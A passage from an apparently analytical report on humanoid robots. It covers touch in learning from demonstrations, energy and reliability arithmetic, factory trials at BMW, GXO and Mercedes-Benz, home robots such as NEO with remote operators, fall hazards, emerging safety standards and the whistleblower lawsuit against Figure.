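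Touch can also help when only the person teaching the robot has it. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) comes closest to comparing a bare hand, remote control and a trained policy on one task. Ten people rolled a peg forwards and back under one finger without seeing it. They first used their own finger, strapped to the robot, and then steered the robot by remote control. The robot was a simple device with two joints and a gel fingertip. While steering, people could always feel the overall force through the controls. In some trials, a pad with 32 tiny inflatable domes also reproduced the pattern of contact on their fingertip. With the pad, they finished 33 percent faster on average than without it, and their movements were 28 percent closer to those of a bare finger.

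The researchers then trained π0.5 on forward-rolling demonstrations made with and without the pad. Both policies received images from the gel fingertip, so the difference was in what the human teachers had felt. The policy trained on demonstrations with the pad succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, and the other in 12 of 19. With so few attempts, that gap could be chance, but the first policy was also 29 percent faster, which was statistically significant. A robot with a good sense of touch may still learn clumsy habits from an operator who can't feel what it is doing.

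One way round this is to record people using their own hands. In *TouchBridge*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted gloves with touch sensors matching those on a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom. People wearing the gloves screwed in a light bulb, applied sauce, picked up fragile objects and turned pages, producing demonstrations seven times as fast as operators teleoperating the robot. Software then converted the recordings into robot movements that kept the same parts of the fingertips in contact with the object. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded in 72.5 percent of trials, close to the 77.5 percent from teleoperated demonstrations.

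The team also converted the demonstrations with two older methods that match finger movements without using touch. Under the same training set-up, success fell to 47.5 percent with one and 30 percent with the other. Because the two hands have different shapes, a robot finger that copies a human finger's path may end up a few millimetres from the object, even though the movement would look right on video.

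### Brooks's argument and the Humanoid Olympics

Brooks raised a similar objection in September 2025 against companies such as Figure and Tesla, which were planning to train humanoids on videos of people at work. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. In each case, though, engineers had first prepared the data in ways suited to the human senses or to human language. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of work on telephone networks. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch, so Brooks argues that training on video leaves out the information that dexterity depends on.

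The argument rests on how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. This takes seven seconds normally and about four times as long after an anaesthetic has numbed the fingertips, because the person fumbles, drops a match and struggles to turn it round. The experiment shows that touch is very useful for this task, but not that it is essential, because the person still lit the match using vision and the sensation left in the rest of the hand.

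Holson, who works with Brooks at the robot company Robust.AI, had similar ideas, and that month he proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 household tasks, three in each of five events. He designed the tasks to be too hard for the methods of the time, which offered little force feedback, no sense of touch, little control over individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots had to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson himself had taken.

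Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had simple grippers, cameras and no force sensors, yet they used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. Holson told the magazine, "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators." Cameras close to the fingers give the policy visual evidence of force, such as a knife tilting and bread flattening as the knife presses into it.

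Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 percent for its policies, after training on less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Two tasks were physically impossible for the robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the new data, without the robot training that its own model had already received. That version never completed a task, so general knowledge of objects like keys and sandwiches evidently couldn't replace experience with a robot.

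The results refute the strong claim that a robot needs touch sensors to spread peanut butter or turn a key. They test Brooks's case against human video less directly, because Physical Intelligence's robots learned these tasks from people operating the robots, not from videos of people doing the tasks by hand. *TouchBridge* supports Brooks on that question, since hand movements transferred much better when the recordings included touch. Brooks also has a point about reliability. A robot that succeeds in half its attempts can win a medal for the first good video, but it isn't reliable enough for a job, and Holson still names reliability and safety as the main obstacles. Robots can do more with cameras than either of them expected, but they may well need touch to succeed consistently.

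Companies are moving towards using both touch and vision. By early 2026 Figure had added touch sensors and palm cameras to its robot, and *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that the company credits them with the robot's more dexterous behaviour. But touch sensors are still more expensive and delicate than cameras, as Holson points out, and they sit on the hands, which get knocked about more than any other part of the robot.

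### An eight-hour shift

A G1 that starts an eight-hour shift with a full two-hour battery needs three battery swaps. Atlas, which runs for about four hours, needs one, or three if it is lifting heavy loads. Two batteries per robot are enough if one can recharge in the time the other takes to run down. A robot that has to stop to recharge loses much more time. If a two-hour battery took an hour and a half to recharge, the robot would work for only five of the eight hours.

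Inefficient walking explains much of this. The power needed to walk is roughly

power = cost of transport × weight × speed

where the cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance, about 0.7 for humanoids and 0.2 for people. A 35-kilogram robot walking at one metre per second needs about 240 watts, so two hours of walking uses 480 watt-hours. If it walked as efficiently as a person, the same energy would last seven hours. Better legs and gaits could therefore do as much for working time as a battery more than three times the size.

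Payload varies even more. A 12-kilogram case of bottled water is at least four times what one G1 arm can lift but well within the 30 kilograms that Atlas can keep lifting. Lifting also heats the motors. Holding an object further from the body takes more torque at the shoulder, and doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat in the motor. A robot may therefore manage a lift once for a video but need to cool down after 50 lifts.

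Reliability depends on both how often the robot fails at a task and how often the machine breaks. The robot maker Humanoid says in *KinetIQ Ascend* that it aims for 99.9 percent success at human speed or faster, because a factory robot repeats its task thousands of times a day. At one pick every ten seconds, that would still mean a failure every 2.8 hours, or about three per shift. At 52 percent success, the robot would fail about every 21 seconds.

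For breakdowns, the usual measure is the mean time between failures. Makers seldom publish one for a humanoid, but it is easy to see why the number of joints matters. If any broken joint stops the robot, and the joints are equally durable and fail independently, then

robot's mean time between failures = joint's mean time between failures / number of joints

Suppose each joint lasts 20,000 hours on average, which is more than nine years of 40-hour weeks. A robot with 30 joints and no fingers would break down about every 667 hours. Adding two hands with 22 joints each would cut this to about 270 hours, or 34 eight-hour shifts. Finger joints are hard to make as durable as hip joints, so adding hands would probably make breakdowns even more frequent than this.

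The battery also has to power the computer, which limits the size of model a robot can carry. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that went on sale in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 130 watts. At that maximum, it would use more than half as much power as walking does on the G1-sized robot above, and would cut two hours of walking to about an hour and 20 minutes.

Each parameter of a model usually takes two bytes. π0.7, with just under 5 billion parameters, needs about 10 gigabytes and fits easily in Thor's memory. ScaleVLA, with 552 billion, needs about 1,100 gigabytes. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 276 gigabytes, more than twice what Thor has.

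Speed is a tighter limit than memory capacity. To write one token, a word or part of a word, a standard language model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory, and Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore write at most about 20 tokens a second, and the 27-billion-parameter model in HITCH about five, or 20 if compressed to half a byte per parameter. At these speeds, a 100-token answer would take 5 to 20 seconds. VLAs such as π0.7 avoid much of this delay by generating movement in whole chunks instead of one number at a time. The largest general-purpose models cannot do this, so they run in data centres, and a humanoid that uses one still needs an onboard policy to keep it upright when the connection drops.

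## Robots at work in factories and warehouses

Factories and warehouses suit today's humanoids better than most places do. The floors are flat, spare batteries are nearby, and the same few parts arrive all day. Months of this work also provide evidence that a four-minute kitchen video can't, because months are long enough for cables to wear out and rare mistakes to happen. Koetsier (2026) reports in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* that the robot maker Hexagon cares most about cycle time (how long one round of the job takes) and how often a person has to intervene.

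Companies seldom publish either. In the table, a dash means that the announcements and reports described below give no figure.

| Robot and site | Job | Work reported | Speed against a person | Interventions | Language model's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW, South Carolina | Load metal parts for welding | Two robots, 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | – | Goal of zero per shift, no result | None mentioned |
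| Figure 03, BMW, South Carolina | Sort parts into trolleys | – | Slower | – | Not stated |
| Digit, GXO, Georgia | Move containers | Over 100,000 containers | – | – | Little to decide |
| Walker S, Chinese car plants | Sort, carry and inspect | – | About 30% in a mock factory | – | Plans work for a group of robots |
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz, Hungary and Germany | Sort metal brackets | 96% success | – | – | Tracks the job while a VLA moves the arms |

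### Figure 02 at BMW

In 2024, BMW first tried Figure's second-generation humanoid at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in what it called a trial run of several weeks. A much longer deployment followed, and it is the best documented of any humanoid in a factory. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three of them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them together. It had about two seconds to place each part, which had to be within 5 millimetres of its proper position.

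Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. Assembly Magazine (2025) puts the number of robots at two. The average pace was therefore

90,000 parts / 1,250 hours = 72 parts per hour

or one part every 50 seconds. With three parts in each cycle, that makes 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. The job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, which would allow nearly 43 cycles and about 129 parts an hour. The robots averaged 56 percent of that.

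A typical cycle may have taken less than 150 seconds, though. Figure doesn't break down the running time, which could include slow early weeks, stoppages on the line and waits for the welding arms. The robots may also have loaded all the parts the line needed. Figure says they contributed to more than 30,000 cars, and 90,000 parts is about three per car, so they seem to have loaded one set for each car.

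Figure also aimed for its robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. It hasn't published results for either target. At 24 cycles an hour, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that barely met the accuracy target would still load about two sets wrongly per shift.

In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Del Rey (2025) asked BMW about this for the Fortune article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, a spokesperson replied that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time, and that it was practising outside production hours. Live production work began around March, still with one robot doing one task.

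Figure's later numbers are consistent with BMW's account. 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks, so the robots can't have worked full shifts for much more than half of the 11 months. But BMW has since confirmed the figure of 30,000 cars in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The robots did a real job for about half a year, though Adcock had described it too early and greatly exaggerated its scale.

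Figure's engineers learned from the deployment that the forearm failed more often than any other part, which a demonstration could not have shown them. It failed so often because it packs three degrees of freedom into a small space that is hard to cool. In the next model, Figure 03, they removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

In its account, Figure credits accurate footwork, hand-eye coordination and tools for calibrating each robot on site, and doesn't mention a language model. This is unsurprising, because the robot loaded the same three parts onto the same fixture all day and had no instructions to interpret.

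Figure 03 has a more varied job in Spartanburg's logistics hall. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them in a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. Web pretraining might help more here, since it seems to make robots better at recognising unfamiliar objects. However, BMW doesn't say which model controls the robot or how many parts it has sorted. The only language feature Adcock mentions is spoken conversation.

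Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, told the New York Times in August 2026 that the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He added that development is moving quickly, but didn't say how much slower the robots are.

### Digit in Georgia and Walker S in China

Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, has done paid work since mid-2024 at a warehouse in Georgia that the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. Digit takes plastic containers off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers there.

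This comes to 270 containers a day over about 17 months, or roughly 370 working days. One robot could move that many in eight hours at one every 107 seconds, and if several robots shared the work, each moved fewer. A person can lift a light container onto a conveyor in a few seconds. Digit must therefore have spent much of its time waiting, moving slowly or switched off, though we can't tell which from the total. The total does show that the machine can repeat a simple movement very many times in a working warehouse.

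A language model would add little to this job. The containers are all similar, the route hardly changes, and the warehouse's software specifies where each container should go.

Black (2026) writes in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that GXO is among the customers due to receive the fifth generation of Digit in the first half of 2027. That is arguably better evidence than the container count, because GXO is still interested after seeing interventions and breakdowns that outsiders haven't. Agility listed its shares in November 2026, and Black expects its quarterly reports to include details of how the robots compare with human workers. Companies have to be more careful in such reports than in press releases.

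In China, UBTech has tried its Walker S humanoids in several car plants, where they sort parts, carry boxes and inspect vehicles. In a mock factory used for training, they worked at about 30 percent of a person's speed, according to press reports. Longer hours could make up for only some of this difference. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do about six hours of human work, which is less than one shift.

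UBTech said in 2025 that a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, was dividing up work among a group of its Walker S1 robots at a Zeekr car factory. Even a slow model can coordinate a group of robots, but factories have long used ordinary scheduling software for this, and UBTech hasn't shown that the language model does it better.

Unitree began working with car factories in 2024, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2026 that its robots there are limited to simple assembly. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports Wang's explanation that they work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task, so Unitree has not deployed them on a large scale. Wang's admission is more credible because he sells humanoids and has good reason to sound optimistic about them.

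### Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz

Language models have their clearest role so far at Mercedes-Benz. In March 2024, the carmaker announced plans for Apptronik's first Apollo robot, which would bring parts to the production line and inspect components (Axios, *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line*, 2024). In November 2026, the work was still a proof of concept.

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in containers in the order the line would need them. Google's reasoning model tracked the whole job, while the VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent.

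At one pick a minute, an eight-hour shift has 480 picks. About 19 of them would fail, or one every 25 minutes. If each failure took a person two minutes to fix, the robot would need 38 minutes of help per shift, and one attendant could look after about a dozen robots. That might be acceptable for dropped brackets, but a bracket in the wrong slot is worse, because people may not notice until an assembly worker reaches for it and the line has to wait. To fail only once per shift, the robot would have to succeed at 99.8 percent of its picks.

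It is also unclear whether the 96 percent refers to single brackets or whole containers, a difference that would matter to a plant manager. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If the figure refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container without a mistake only about two times in three. If it refers to whole containers, the robot got each bracket right about 99.6 percent of the time, and the 480 picks would include only two failures.

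Besides the number of attempts, the companies haven't disclosed how long the trial ran or whether the robot kept up with the line, as 凤凰网科技 points out. They describe the robot as autonomous, but the reports don't include how many engineers stood by or how often they stepped in. Robotics 24/7 reports in *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* that Apptronik also collects training data at Mercedes and GXO through both teleoperation and autonomous work, so the Apollo robots at these sites don't always work autonomously.

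Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training, and that its performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Conventional robot cells often take much longer to design and install. Google DeepMind advertises that its model can be adapted to a new two-armed robot in a "few hours", but making a robot move at all is much easier than making it reliable at a factory job.

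It is unclear how much of the 96 percent is due to language training. The VLA presumably gained from it, as other VLAs have. The reasoning model's contribution is less clear, because a car plant's software already has a list of which bracket comes next, and a simple program could send that list to the VLA one line at a time. The model would be most useful when something unexpected happened, such as two brackets hooking together or a bin running empty. The published results don't include how often that occurred or what the robot did about it.

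### Atlas, Aeon and Optimus

Three other programmes get a lot of attention, but there is less factory work to report from them.

Hyundai, which now owns all of Boston Dynamics, intends to have Atlas organise parts for human assembly workers. In January 2026 it said Atlas would start this work at its Georgia plant in 2028 and begin assembly work from 2030. In August, Carscoops still described this as a plan. Atlas has the strength and battery system for industrial work, but there is no published record of hours worked, parts handled or interventions on a Hyundai line.

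Hexagon's Aeon has a human torso and arms but rolls on wheels, though the company says it can also climb stairs. BMW is trying it at several jobs, including picking up a car's spoiler in a particular way and carrying it about 30 metres from one line to another. Aeon is better known for the figure of 1,000 robots at Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and motors. Koetsier describes this as a plan that could eventually grow to 1,000, not a firm order for that many. Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, talks about spreading a fleet across several factories, rather than the single factory mentioned in the headline.

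Tesla has the boldest plans, but Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in the company's factories and was there mainly to learn. That same month, Tesla announced it would stop making two of its car models in California to free up space for building Optimus. That decision isn't evidence that the robots can build cars.

### When a simpler machine would do

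Car factories are already full of robots. A conventional arm bolted to the floor is fast, strong and accurate, and can run for years. But the part must arrive in the same place each time, or at least within view of a camera, and the job must stay the same long enough to repay the cost of installing the arm. Sheet-metal loading at BMW nearly meets these conditions, and the next machine in the line was a conventional arm.

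The humanoid's advantage was that it could walk. Figure estimates that its robots covered more than 200 miles, or about 11 metres for each of the 30,000 cycles. A fixed arm couldn't have reached the racks, so BMW would have had to rebuild the work area by moving them closer or installing a conveyor. With the humanoid, it could leave most of the area as it was.

But a robot doesn't need legs to cover 11 metres of flat floor. Legs would be useful on a ship, on a building site or in an old warehouse with steps, but most of the jobs in this section take place on smooth concrete. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful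 in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are", and Hexagon evidently agrees about the legs.

Armstrong's prices are a figure of speech, but the real ones are now partly public. Agility's first customers for the new Digit will pay $100,000 a year per robot, according to Black. What that buys depends on how long and how fast the robot works:

cost per hour of human work replaced = yearly price / (hours worked per year × speed relative to a person)

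| Hours per year | Speed relative to a person | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | 100% | $50 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | 100% | $25 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | 50% | $50 |
| 7,000 (20 hours a day, 350 days) | 30% | $48 |

If a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour with benefits, only the second of these robots saves money, and that calculation leaves out the cost of the people who have to help it. Doubling the robot's speed would save the customer as much as halving its rent.

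The strongest argument for a humanoid is that it can do more than one job. Suppose a factory has three small tasks that each take two hours a day, and a fixed robot cell for any one of them costs $250,000. Over five years, a humanoid at $100,000 a year costs $500,000, which is twice the price of one cell but less than the $750,000 for three, which would stand idle most of the day. Robert makes this argument for Aeon. Demand shifts around a factory, and a robot that can move to the bottleneck may be worth more than several fixed ones. BMW makes a more modest case, calling humanoids a complement to its existing automation for monotonous, physically awkward or dangerous work, and doesn't suggest that they will replace the welding arms.

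Language models could matter most in a factory by making it much quicker to teach a robot its second and third jobs, though they are unlikely to make each pick faster. If engineers have to retrain the robot for weeks each time, as Wang's account implies, a "general-purpose" humanoid is in practice a slow single-purpose one. If a supervisor could explain the new job in a few sentences and correct the robot a few times, as Physical Intelligence did with its air fryer, the three-task factory above would start to look realistic. The most important measure is therefore the time between first describing a new job and the robot doing it reliably. Cardenas's few weeks is the only such figure any of these programmes has offered, and it comes without a definition of "reliably".

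### What we can learn from selected sites

Factory trials are as selective as demonstration videos. Robot makers and their customers picked jobs they thought a humanoid could do, and they don't usually publicize pilots that end early. The published trials are therefore a poor guide to what an average buyer should expect.

Some of the buyers also have a stake in the robots' success. Hyundai owns the maker of Atlas, Tesla makes Optimus for itself, and Mercedes has invested in Apptronik. They may accept a robot that loses money because they want to learn from it or see its maker succeed. This doesn't make the parts counts false, but it makes a robot's presence in a factory weak evidence that the robot is worth its cost. BMW's decision to give Figure a second, harder job is stronger evidence, though BMW may also be paying partly for experience.

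Long deployments provide good evidence about a robot's hardware and about whether a particular job is feasible. Half a year at BMW revealed that the forearm was a weak point, which no benchmark would have done.

These deployments provide very little evidence about how much language models help. The two longest records, at BMW and GXO, come from jobs in which a language model had no obvious role, so they can't count as successes for language models. The Mercedes work combined language models with new hands, new training data, a whole-body robot and a team of engineers, and no one has reported how the same robot performs without the reasoning model.

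A factory would be an ideal place to test whether a reasoning model makes a humanoid robot more reliable. Apollo could alternate every hour between the reasoning model and a simple program that reads the parts list, using the same bins, brackets and arms, and somebody could count the failures with each. The test would need about 1,100 picks with each version to detect a difference between success rates of 96 and 98 percent, which would take about five eight-hour shifts at one pick a minute.

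## Home robots, remote operators and physical safety

Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories because they are less predictable. Kitchen layouts differ from home to home, people move chairs during the day, and a toddler, a cat or a wine glass may be in the robot's path. A factory can fence off an area, train its staff and keep the robot on one job.

Home robots also get less practice at each job. A factory robot that picks one part a minute makes more attempts in a shift than a home robot that unloads the dishwasher once a day makes in a year. In a household with 30 kinds of chore, each of which comes up three times a week, even a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time would fail about once a week. Either the owner, who bought the robot to avoid the work, or a stranger connected over the internet would then have to step in.

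### NEO and its rivals

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the robotics company 1X. According to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*, it is 5 feet 5 inches (1.65 metres) tall and weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kilograms). In October 2025, 1X began taking orders with a refundable $200 deposit. NEO costs $20,000 to buy, or $499 a month to rent for at least six months (DroneXL, 2025), so renting costs less for the first 40 months. According to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details*, buyers in the United States get priority delivery in 2026, renters wait longer, and other countries follow in 2027.

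Customer deliveries of NEO had apparently not begun by November 3, 2026. That day, in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, Koetsier (2026) called the robot "upcoming" and mentioned the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes in 2026.

Other home humanoids are further off. The New York start-up Tuesday Labs takes $200 deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot with simple grippers that is meant to tidy rooms and remember where it last saw the keys. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the projected price is $20,000, deliveries are planned for 2028 or later, and the hardware still needs a major redesign. In late November the Chinese carmaker Xpeng showed its Iron humanoid, which has 1,500 touch sensors. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reports that the company's co-president expects the robot to be in homes in one to two years.

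1X says that NEO works autonomously by default, but the company promises only modest functions from the first day. The Robot Report lists opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night. For chores that NEO can't do on its own, the owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely.

A Wall Street Journal reviewer who tried NEO around the time orders opened found it slow and error-prone and saw it do nothing autonomously, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. Since people were choosing the movements, those errors point to problems with the hands, the operator's view or the controls rather than a lack of intelligence. The test is also more than a year old. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's tendon-driven hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but concludes that the robot still needs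 reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Repeating the Journal's test in a customer's home, with nobody controlling the robot, would be the best way to measure its progress.

Language models have a clear but limited role in NEO. DroneXL describes a movement model called Redwood, which learned from teleoperated robots and has 160 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as π0.7. A separate large language model handles conversation and remembers what people have told it. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes NEO's AI as a mixture of OpenAI's models and 1X's own.

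Koetsier gives an example of how separate talking and housework are. 1X's chief designer posted a video of a NEO head, rejected for a factory defect, sitting on some books. When someone asks it to pick a film, it opens the television's menu and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. Employees reportedly use such heads to control devices at home. This may be a good product, but it doesn't need arms or legs and would be much cheaper without them.

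### Paying for a person at the controls

Remote operation lets 1X sell a robot that can't yet do much alone, but it is expensive. The operators work in the United States, and if one costs the company $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 20 hours a month, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot. Remote operation is also slow. On the building site described earlier, a remotely controlled G1 took about three times as long as a person to paint with a roller. At that pace, the robot would need 40 minutes to do housework that takes a person about 13. NEO has different hands and controls, so this is only a rough guide, but 1X can hardly make money from subscriptions unless the robot soon does most chores by itself.

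The company gets training data in return. A thousand homes that each used an operator for an hour a day would produce 365,000 hours of recordings in a year, about 900 times the wheeled-robot housework data behind π0.5. NEO's recordings would also come from customers' homes, with real clutter and a variety that would be hard to stage. It is unclear whether a thousand customers will put up with a slow robot for long enough.

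Early customers also give up some privacy. An operator has to see the room to work in it, so a stranger may see unopened post, medicine bottles or a child in pyjamas. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid* reports that early customers must agree to remote guidance and to data collection in their homes. They keep some control, because they schedule the sessions, approve each takeover, and can bar the robot from certain rooms and have the software blur people.

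Each of these protections has a drawback or a gap. A robot that may not enter the bedroom can't put clean clothes away there. Blurring hides a face but not the name on an envelope, and hiding more of the image makes it harder to steer the robot's hand. Approving each session limits live viewing, but the company may still find a recording useful long after the session ends. Guests, cleaners and children haven't signed anything. eWeek mentions people who need help with dressing or washing among those 1X eventually hopes to serve. They would benefit most from the robot, but would also have to expose the most private moments.

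A human cleaner sees the same rooms as a remote operator, which customers might accept, but the cleaner doesn't record the visit and the household knows who is there.

### When the power goes off

Most industrial machines have a red button that cuts power to the motors. When it is pressed, a conventional robot arm applies its brakes and stays where it is, which is usually safe, but a standing humanoid falls over. In *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

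A rough calculation gives the size of the hazard. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of length L and mass m that tips over about its feet. All the energy it had from standing upright becomes motion:

energy = mgL / 2

speed of the head at the floor = √(3gL)

A falling robot of NEO's size would hit the floor with about 240 joules of energy, its head moving at 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. The head of Unitree's H2, which *Media Monitor* lists at 1.8 metres and 70 kilograms, would land only slightly faster, but the fall would release about 620 joules. Making a robot lighter therefore reduces the energy of a fall much more than making it a little shorter. Modelled as a rod that starts from a lean of five degrees, the NEO-sized robot takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, which is enough time for an alert adult to step aside but not for a baby to move away.

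Real robots have knees that fold, which would usually soften the fall but make its direction harder to predict. A robot that falls on a staircase, or while holding a pan of hot oil, could do far more harm than the formula indicates.

Engineers can have the robot stop in stages instead. It freezes its arms, stands still, lowers itself into a crouch or onto the floor, and only then cuts the power. This works well when the danger is outside the robot, such as a child running towards it, but badly when the fault is in the balance controller, a leg motor or the battery, because the robot needs all of them to get down. Freezing the arms can also be the wrong response, for example when the robot has pinned somebody's hand against a worktop and needs to release it.

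A wide, heavy base on wheels stays upright without power, which avoids most of the problem. It can't climb stairs, but many homes have none, and the robots π0.5 controlled for tidying also used wheels. In homes, the safety argument against legs may be stronger than the cost argument General Motors makes against them in factories.

### Standards for robots that can fall

No published ISO standard was written for this hazard in industry. According to the proposal that led ISO to start work on one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply in factories.

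The new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill that gap. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot parts and has people in the working group. As of June 2026, the document was a committee draft out for consultation and still needed a wider vote and final approval.

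Even when the draft is finished, it won't cover NEO in a home. It applies to workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, and it specifically excludes household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that a person steers remotely all day would fall outside it even in a factory.

For homes, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482, a 2014 standard. ISO (2014) limits it to robots on the ground that travel no faster than 20 kilometres an hour. It deals mainly with harm to people but includes pets and property where appropriate. A revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached ISO's final approval phase by June 2026 and takes account of physical contact between people and robots.

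Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision is too weak. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports Lee's complaint that the revision covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The working group would probably defend it as Novanta defends the industrial standard, by arguing that detailed rules would go out of date as the technology changes and that makers should choose how to reach a safe result. This argument is reasonable for design but less convincing for measurements, because a buyer can't compare two robots' safety if each maker has chosen its own test.

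BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (January 2026) is a British consultation draft of an international safety standard for household robots. China's industry ministry proposed in August to write at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some for safety, ethics and grading robots' abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry counts more than 400 humanoid models from Chinese companies.

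Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or the effects on people who live with a robot. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM identifies untrained users as another neglected risk. Warehouse workers can take a safety course before working near Digit, but homes include people who can't, such as a four-year-old who wants to hug the robot.

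### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious public allegation about a humanoid's strength comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. The suit alleges that he told his superiors the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he says he warned Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer. Figure dismissed Gruendel that September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints".

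Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* describes further claims that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch-deep (6-millimetre) gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it after the funding round. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. According to the news summary site AllMind, Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed him for poor performance and intends to fight the case.

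These are one side's allegations, and both Gruendel and Figure have money at stake. Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit. The claim about strength is physically plausible, since a robot that can do heavy work can also hit hard. The claim about the refrigerator door is the easiest to check, because there should be a damaged door, a repair bill or a recording from the robot's sensors. The alleged change to the safety plan would matter more if it proved true, because any strong machine can malfunction and people's safety depends on how the company prepares for that.

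There are still too few home humanoids for accident records to show how dangerous they are. Suppose 1,000 of them worked two hours a day for a year, or 730,000 hours in total, without seriously injuring anyone. By the same reasoning as for a perfect run of demonstrations, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury in about 240,000 hours. At that rate, robots working the same hours in ten million homes would cause about 30,000 serious injuries a year. A company therefore couldn't use a first year without serious injuries to show that its robot was safe enough for everybody.

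### Recognising danger and limiting force

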